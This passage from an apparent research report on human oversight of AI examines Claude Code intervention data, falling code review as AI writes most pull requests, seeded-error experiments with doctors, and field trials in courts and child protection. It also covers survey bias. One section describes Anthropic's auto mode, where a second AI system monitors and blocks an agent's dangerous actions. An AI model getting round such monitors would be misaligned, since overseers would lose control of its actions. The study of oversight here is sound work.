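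This is plausible and would be a reasonable use of limited attention, but not every interruption is a correction. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they stepped in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Turns may also last longer when an agent runs without asking for approval, which gives the user more chances to interrupt. The news site The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

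The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. Only some people who try Claude Code reach 750 sessions, and those who found it unreliable may have stopped earlier.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, because they became complacent, or both.

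Anthropic's data on agents that customers built on its models are more relevant to how many deployers have human oversight. In a sample of nearly a million actions by these agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Oversight therefore seems to be less common where mistakes are harder to spot, since people have more to check in complex work.

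These shares are rough. Claude itself classified the actions from limited context, and may have missed reviews that took place later in a customer's own software. They are shares of actions, not organisations, so a company whose agent edits files all day counts for much more than one whose agent sends a few emails. A human counted as "involved" may only have typed the original request.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with "auto mode" as the default for most individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Besides its experiment, Anthropic also cites records of sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

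A difference that large is hard to dismiss, but it could have several causes. Users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and only flagged sessions counted. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the mode prevented no harm. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents work longer without stopping, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

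### When there is more code than people can review

Software companies also keep detailed records of a later stage of review. A developer normally proposes a change to a program in a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

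| Share of pull requests that received | Early in the period | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did no less work than before, but they reviewed a smaller share of the code because there was so much more of it. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. The share of pull requests that received comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the number that received them rose by about two-thirds.

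Reviewers also don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the order to double output, the AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion.

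An approval without comments, like a loan officer's click on "approve", doesn't show how carefully the person reviewed the work. The records don't show how long anyone spent looking at the code, and the delay before an approval is a poor substitute because the request may have sat unopened for most of that time.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain, which may take years to appear. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people would previously have found, or human review may not have been catching many before.

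The company was unusually committed to AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than those at most companies. A larger set of records from public projects shows less change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024, before agents came into use. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

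That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Some AI-written code leaves no trace and would count as human work, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The clearest decline is among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. The review rate for their work fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Colleagues were therefore already reviewing less of these contributors' work before agents arrived, and a company that tracks only its average review rate could easily overlook them.

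## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Case records rarely show which of a system's outputs were wrong, so researchers sometimes run seeded-error experiments. Reviewers work through cases with the system's advice, and the researchers deliberately make some of that advice wrong. The researchers can then measure the catch rate and the false override rate directly.

The lender could test its own loan officers this way. Suppose it takes 200 old loans whose outcomes are known, attaches the right recommendation to 160 and the wrong one to 40, and gives them to an officer as if they were new applications. If she changes 10 of the wrong recommendations and eight of the right ones, her catch rate is 25% and her false override rate is 5%. Some of the 30 errors she missed may have been hard cases, so the lender would also need a group of officers who judge the same applications with correct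 advice or none.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the product was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

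| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. They might have misread some of those images without any advice, though, since they also went against nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

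Language models write fluently, which might make errors in their advice harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, graders did not know which group a doctor was in.

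Doctors given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points, give or take about eight.

The 76.1% covers three cases with wrong advice and three with good advice, so it understates the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, doctors got the diagnosis right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. Some of them never read the advice, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other 30% did as well as the comparison group, those who read a wrong recommendation reached the right diagnosis only about half the time.

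This is a rough estimate of the catch rate, but it suggests that a serious problem remained after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether doctors would have done better by ignoring it. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

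### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

People do not always defer to AI, as researchers mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found when they tested professionals in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much borrowed money to return. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between pairs of applicants 12 times, and earned more if the applicant they picked had worked harder or repaid more.

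About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The AI's fault was a general bias towards some applicants, whereas a strict seeded-error experiment would use a known mistake about a particular applicant.

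Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard automated advice, rather than automation bias.

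Yet the advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. Reviewers can evidently pass on a system's bias even when they reject much of its advice.

EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support this, but the payments gave participants a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because the generic models predicted performance slightly better than the fair ones in the researchers' own checks (about 91% accuracy compared with 85%). Real recruiters may face a similar conflict. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better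 guidance on when to override the system.

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite earlier research, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) work on civil servants, which suggests that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. Their own evidence for this is mixed. They conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, but personal preferences influenced choices about as much when people had no AI.

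### Seeing an error and overruling it

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, assigned each breast image a BI-RADS category and separately chose how to manage the patient. The researchers showed them some AI risk estimates that were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that residents categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They combined a wrong category with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

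Most experiments record only the final decision, but signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, can help. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some of them look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overrules the system whenever the impression passes her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one, in standard deviations:

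d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrules wrong and correct outputs equally often, which means she can't tell them apart.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are loan officers at the lender:

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
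| Ana | 60% | 5% | 0.253 − (−1.645) | 1.90 |
| Ben | 15% | 0.2% | −1.036 − (−2.878) | 1.84 |

Ana catches four times as many errors as Ben, but he distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones almost as well as she does. He catches fewer because he needs to be much surer before he overrules the model. If he lowered his threshold until he wrongly changed 5% of correct recommendations, as Ana does, he would catch about 58% of the errors. Like the Polish clerks who feared their supervisors, he would probably gain more from a manager who made it easier to overrule the model than from training.

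The same formula can be applied to the mammography experiment by counting any rating that differs from a correct suggestion as a false override. This gives a d′ of about 0 for inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for moderately experienced ones and 0.8 for the very experienced. These values are somewhat too low, because radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category are counted as having missed the error. Still, the less experienced radiologists seem to have had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and if they had been more willing to overrule the system, they would have rejected many correct suggestions too.

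The formula is less reliable for people who almost never overrule the system. Ben's false override rate of 0.2% means he wrongly changes two out of every 1,000 correct recommendations. If he changed five, his d′ would fall to about 1.5. A lender would need records of several thousand decisions to tell which rate was correct.

### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience made a large difference in a second radiology experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made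 only 30 readings in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order by experience matches the mammography results.

The very experienced mammography readers did worse, perhaps because judging whether an image belongs one category higher or lower is harder than dismissing a mark on a normal blood vessel. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could check a score against a family's real history.

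The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is not encouraging. A reviewer who can see the system's reasoning can look for flaws in it, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered again after seeing a language model's diagnosis of a blood disease, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the diagnosis was misleading, seeing the reasoning did not reduce its effect on their answers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 7 to nearly 7,000, so the estimates are too imprecise to show much about the size of the effect. In the hiring and lending experiment, the AI graded each of an applicant's characteristics separately, but its discriminatory grades still influenced professionals.

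A warning about a particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models, shown as a number with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

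That is a useful gain for a simple measure, but it may be smaller in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, similar models may well make it too, and the light would then turn green. A doctor who has learned to trust the light might then check less carefully than she would without it. The trial also tested both cues together, so we can't tell how much the general accuracy figure contributed.

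None of these experiments varied several other conditions that managers control. The lender could give officers ten minutes per application instead of two, hold them personally responsible for errors they approve, or make them record their own decision before they see the model's. Each could plausibly raise the catch rate. Personal responsibility could also lower it, if officers expected more blame for approving a bad loan against the model's advice than for approving one the model had recommended.

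### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Errors planted in experiments are far more common than real errors usually are. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment, and half of the cases seen by the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice. In the lender's example, the credit model gets 4% of applications wrong, so an officer would see on average 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

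This changes which kind of reviewer is most useful. The table shows how many wrong decisions would remain out of 1,000 if Ana or Ben reviewed them all.

| | Model gets 4% wrong | Model gets 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 300 |
| Review by Ana | 64 | 155 |
| Review by Ben | 36 | about 256 |

Ana's review improves the overall result a lot when errors are common, but makes it worse when they are rare, because she then catches 24 errors but spoils 48 correct decisions. A sensible reviewer who learns that the model is nearly always right should therefore overrule it less readily, and will catch a smaller share of its errors. A low catch rate in daily work doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer has become lazy.

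Which reviewer is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At a 4% error rate, Ana catches 18 more errors than Ben but spoils about 46 more correct decisions. She is still the better reviewer if missing an error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision. That could easily be true when the missed error leaves a cancer undetected or a woman without police protection.

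*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that if AI sorts images so that one reading list contains an unusually high share of cancers, radiologists may subconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious. Likewise, a reviewer who meets three errors in six cases in an experiment may become more suspicious than she would be at work. This effect probably makes experiments overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in daily use.

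The effects of other differences between trials and clinical practice are harder to predict. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of language-model support for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. A doctor in a clinic can ask another question or order a test, which should help her catch errors, but she may have less time because other patients are waiting. Her mistakes can also harm patients, unlike a participant's mistakes on a fictitious case.

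An organisation could reduce these doubts by planting a few errors in its normal work. The lender might add 50 wrong recommendations over a month and have a second officer correct any that the first missed before they affected a customer. If the officers caught about a quarter of them, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points. That estimate would be imprecise, but the lender would learn much more from it than from its override rate.

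### Trials in courts and child protection

Field trials avoid the artificial setting by using real cases. Researchers choose at random which cases come with a system's advice, then compare the decisions and what happened to people afterwards. These trials show whether people decide better with the system than without it, but they don't give a catch rate because nobody plants errors.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not.

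The researchers wanted to know whether those decisions were better, but nobody can observe what a defendant given bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment makes the comparison possible. Suppose each group has 1,000 similar defendants. In both groups, the judge releases 600 people without bail who stay out of trouble. She also releases some who commit a new crime, 150 in the group without the tool and 140 in the group with it. Because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble, so about the same number in each were given bail unnecessarily. The tool has then prevented 10 mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes is still unknown.

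In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the tool more often but made about as many mistakes as before. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. If the judge had followed every recommendation, the override rate would have fallen to zero, but the decisions would probably have been worse.

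A larger trial in Utah found a similar change in behaviour. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the tool recommended release, judges imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases if they did not see the recommendation and 72% if they did (calculated from the paper's results). Across all cases, seeing the recommendation raised agreement between judges and the tool by about six percentage points, similar to the increase in Wisconsin.

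The Utah judges were harsher than the tool, while the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. The risk scores work the same way in both places, but each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning them into recommendations. Judges who override the tool may therefore disagree with their jurisdiction's rules rather than with the predicted risk, as in Kentucky. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Requiring bail from a defendant who would reoffend either way does not prevent the offence, even though the judge has assessed the risk correctly.

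The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Results from child protection are more promising.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

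Among 4,681 children, those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also showed a small, statistically significant improvement (p = 0.046). Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families overall.

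They also did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before, so they can't have achieved this just by following the tool. The score summarised a family's history with the agency but did not account for the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the history already summarised, teams paid more attention to the family's current situation. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They had to simulate that comparison because leaving the decision to software was neither legal nor practical.

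Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) also found benefits in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, but supervisors in their trial did respond to high scores. They studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. With the score, supervisors arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, whereas in Colorado they did not fall significantly. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who is watching a family. The hospital records in Colorado are therefore stronger evidence that children were safer.

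## How far self-reported answers can be trusted

Experiments and trials can show how well reviewers handle a set of cases, but not how many organisations have reviewers or test their systems. Researchers mostly have to ask about that, and the answers can be false. A respondent may not know what her organisation does, or may know and prefer not to say. She may also misjudge her own work. These errors don't all bias a survey in the same direction, and correcting one may not correct the others.

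### Answers from people who don't know

In a survey published in July, SANS Institute (2026), a company that trains security staff, questioned 536 security and IT practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, but only 36% of the practitioners said the same. SANS commented that a programme that the people doing the work can't see "is not governing much in practice".

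That comment assumes that the programmes the leaders reported exist. Some leaders may have counted a programme that they had approved but nobody had started. There may also be no real gap between leaders and practitioners. SANS does not say that the two groups worked for the same organisations, and an organisation with a chief information security officer is more likely than others to have a formal programme. With only 57 leaders, the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be almost 14 points even if both groups were random samples.

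Another SANS result makes it less likely that the practitioners who did not report a formal programme were unaware of one. SANS reports that 76% now hold a governance role for their organisation's AI. If this is a share of the practitioners, at least 40% of them help to govern AI but did not report a formal programme, and they should be well placed to know whether one exists.

Even the person best placed to answer a survey question may not know the answer. For the UK breaches survey, Ipsos asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for cyber security, yet DSIT reports that 22% of businesses did not know whether they had any insurance against cyber risks. Since 47% said they were insured, the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 69%, even if every definite answer was correct. Similarly, 18% did not know whether they held any of three security accreditations.

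The answers DSIT published imply that at most about 7% of those asked about AI security said "don't know", a smaller share than for the insurance question. Businesses are unlikely to know more about the security of their AI than about their own insurance, so the difference probably comes from the wording. A manager can tell when she doesn't know whether her business has an insurance policy, but "practices or processes" is vague enough that she can usually think of something that fits.

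Some respondents probably also say yes to whatever sounds familiar. Interviewers read out the names of several government schemes and asked whether the business had heard of them. One was new to the survey, the Software Security Code of Practice, which the government had launched only in May 2025. Within months, 22% of businesses said they had heard of it, compared with 17% for Cyber Essentials, which DSIT has asked about for years. Among micro businesses, the figures were 21% and 14%. A simpler explanation than good publicity is that the new code's name sounds like something a respondent must have come across.

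This kind of guess is more tempting when the software was bought from a supplier. In longer interviews, DSIT found that a few organisations assumed their data was encrypted without being certain, particularly when it was in a supplier's system. A manager at the lender might likewise assume that the chatbot's supplier has tested it, and honestly but wrongly report in a survey that the lender's AI has had a security test.

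Respondents may also fail to report tests they don't know about. In a large bank, the team that runs the chatbot may have hired a red team without telling the head of security, who then answers that no testing was done.

### Answers that make the respondent look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, trace it to fear of a material penalty, concern about what others will think, and reluctance to admit something that conflicts with one's self-image. All three could affect a security chief who has never had the company's chatbot tested. Her answer might reach an insurer or a customer, or embarrass her in front of her peers. Even on an anonymous form, she would be admitting to herself that she had neglected part of her job.

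The best way to measure the bias is to compare each person's answer with a record of what they did. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that make this comparison, and found that the accuracy of answers varies widely by subject. In Uganda, 85% of businesses that had evaded tax denied it. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official record. Most errors made people look better. People who had done something disapproved of often denied it, while few others falsely confessed. For approved behaviour such as voting, false claims were far more common than false denials.

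Even with a 96% overall match, a sizeable share of the people with something to hide may have answered falsely. If 80% of the people surveyed had voted and all the wrong answers came from the other 20%, then 4 out of every 20 non-voters, or one in five, falsely claimed to have voted.

Answers about security testing are probably more reliable than answers about tax evasion, but less reliable than answers about voting. Organisations have less to fear from telling the truth than tax evaders do, because few would be fined for saying that they haven't tested their AI. But people know whether they went to a polling station, whereas "testing" is a loose term. A respondent who would never lie outright can still say yes when it's unclear whether what her organisation did counts as testing.

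The evidence about AI itself comes mainly from students. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas note that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points, and they suspect social desirability bias is one reason. They asked 338 university students about their own use and about their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the figure for their peers was about 90%. Every student is also somebody's peer, so the two figures should roughly agree if both are accurate.

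The researchers then asked undergraduates why they thought the gap existed. Most pointed to shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students also don't want their peers to think they are dishonest.

Shame probably accounts for some of the 30-point gap, but how much is unclear because students may also overestimate other people's use of AI. The students in the second survey were explaining other people's answers, not admitting that they had given false answers themselves.

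The wording of the questions may matter too. According to the university's article, students were asked how frequently "you" use AI and how frequently "your peers" do. In a class where 60% of students use AI, a student who never does could truthfully answer that her peers use it sometimes. If many students answered this way, the 90% would be the share who believe that some of their peers use AI, which is bound to be higher than the share who use it themselves.

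The gap nearly disappears in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of another university, an elite college. Students there estimated on average that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while the actual rate in the study's data was 61.6%. The largest overestimates came from groups that used AI less, such as humanities students, who may have been judging by the campus as a whole. This suggests that ordinary misjudgement of other people can explain the gap, even if students aren't ashamed to report their own use.

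The socially approved answer also depends on the setting. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might exaggerate their use of AI if their employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. At the software company whose technology chief told staff to double their output with AI, a developer would be unlikely to boast about working without it.

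The socially approved answer is much clearer for questions about testing and checking. Few customers or regulators would think less of a lender for testing its chatbot, or of a loan officer for reading the file. Social desirability bias therefore probably leads respondents to overstate how much they test and to underreport relying on AI without checking it. There will be exceptions, such as a security chief who plays down her existing testing because she wants a bigger budget, or a cautious one who refuses to discuss her company's defences with a stranger on the telephone.

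### Misjudging one's own work

People can also be wrong about their own work even when they have nothing to hide. One example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

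Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times were also self-reported. Developers logged how long they spent on each task, and typically recorded their screens while they worked. The trial therefore relied on developers to report how long particular tasks took, but found them badly wrong about the more general question of how much AI had helped. Answering that question requires comparing the time they spent with the time they would have spent without AI, which they never observe.

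A worker who says she checks AI output "most of the time" is also generalising over perhaps hundreds of occasions. She may remember the afternoon she spent tracing a wrong figure and forget the 20 summaries she pasted without reading. Her answer could be honest but very inaccurate, though the trial measured only speed and so doesn't show whether people usually overestimate their checking.

The slowdown may be out of date, because the developers used AI tools from early 2025. METR started a larger trial in August 2025. In a February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals run from a substantial reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers the new data unreliable because some developers would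 no longer work without AI, so the trial may have missed the people and tasks that benefit most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, so a developer who says today that AI saves her 20% of her time may well be right.

METR returned to self-reports in a survey of technical workers (349 of them, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and METR (2026) puts the median increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. The answers were fairly consistent, and METR found serious anomalies in only 3% of them. But consistency is a weak test of accuracy, because a developer who wrongly believes that AI saves her time will believe it throughout the questionnaire.

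METR's own staff reported smaller increases in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. They may have judged their work more accurately, or just lowered their answers because they knew that people tend to exaggerate.

### How much false answers could change the figures

If we knew how often respondents answer falsely, we could correct a survey result. Let *b* be the share of organisations with a practice that say they have it, and *a* the share of organisations without it that claim it anyway. The reported share consists of true claims and false ones:

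reported share = true share × *b* + (1 − true share) × *a*

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (reported share − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations say they have a process to assess AI tools. If 95% of organisations with a process say they have one, and 30% of those without a process also say they have one, the true share is (64 − 30) / (95 − 30), or 52%. If the 30% is instead 50%, the true share is 31%.

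These values of *a* and *b* are assumptions. The AI security surveys by DSIT, the Forum, HackerOne and Pentera rely on respondents' own answers, so they can't be used to measure either value. The studies that Bursztyn and colleagues compare with records cover subjects such as crime, health and voting, but not security. The correction can still show which errors would matter. The table keeps *b* at 95% and varies *a* for both the Forum's figure and DSIT's 24%.

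| Share of organisations without the practice that claim it (*a*) | True share if 64% report it | True share if 24% report it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 16% |
| 20% | 59% | 5% |
| 30% | 52% | impossible |
| 50% | 31% | impossible |

False claims distort the lower figure more, because more organisations lack the practices and could claim to have them. If a fifth of UK businesses without AI security practices claimed to have some, only about 5% of businesses that use or may soon use AI would really have them. The rate of false claims could be 30% or higher among the security executives in the Forum's survey, but not among the owners of small businesses in the UK survey, because the reported share would then be at least 30% rather than 24%.

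A lower *b* has the opposite effect. Suppose that 30% of organisations without a process claim to have one, but only 80% of those with a process report it, because respondents in the other 20% don't know about it. The true share behind the Forum's 64% would then be 68%. Respondents' ignorance in large organisations could therefore offset much of the exaggeration, but we can't tell whether it does from the 64% alone.

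False claims are unlikely to explain all of the Forum's reported rise from 37% to 64%. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 95% in both years, the true share would have doubled from 32% to 64%. It could have stayed at 32% only if *a* had jumped from 10% to about 50% in a single year. An increase in *a* to 20% is more plausible, because AI security became more fashionable, but the true share would still have risen to 59%. The change in the answer options is a stronger reason to doubt the rise.

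The same equation limits how much workers can be hiding. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of workers who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Assuming that false confessions are rare, at most about a third of those who had done so denied it, compared with 85% of the Ugandan tax evaders. The share would be a third if every AI user surveyed had done so, and smaller if fewer had. Workers may be less frank about how often they skip the check, and answer "sometimes" when "often" would be more accurate.

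### Ways to get better answers

Making answers anonymous is the simplest way to reduce embarrassment. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey about a local election. Respondents over-reported voting by 4.2% on the telephone and 2.8% on the web. The difference is small, but it matters here because 94% of organisations in the UK breaches survey answered by telephone. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports a bigger contrast from a small pilot study. About a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism in an anonymous survey, but only one of 15 agreed to an interview. The other 14 may have been ashamed or too busy.

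Promises of anonymity work only if people believe them. The script for the UK government's 2024 survey of AI users promised businesses "the strictest confidence" and then told them that the interviewer's company records every call. Respondents at a large company may also fear being identified because few others share its size, sector and region. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that too much reassurance can backfire by suggesting that a question is sensitive. Promises of anonymity also don't prevent errors by managers who don't know the answer or have misjudged their own habits.

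A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. Suppose a bank with 1,000 loan officers gives half of them a list of three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and asks only how many are true. The other half get the same list plus "I approved a recommendation without opening the file". If the first group averages 1.4 true statements and the second 1.9, the difference suggests that 50% of officers have approved a recommendation without opening the file.

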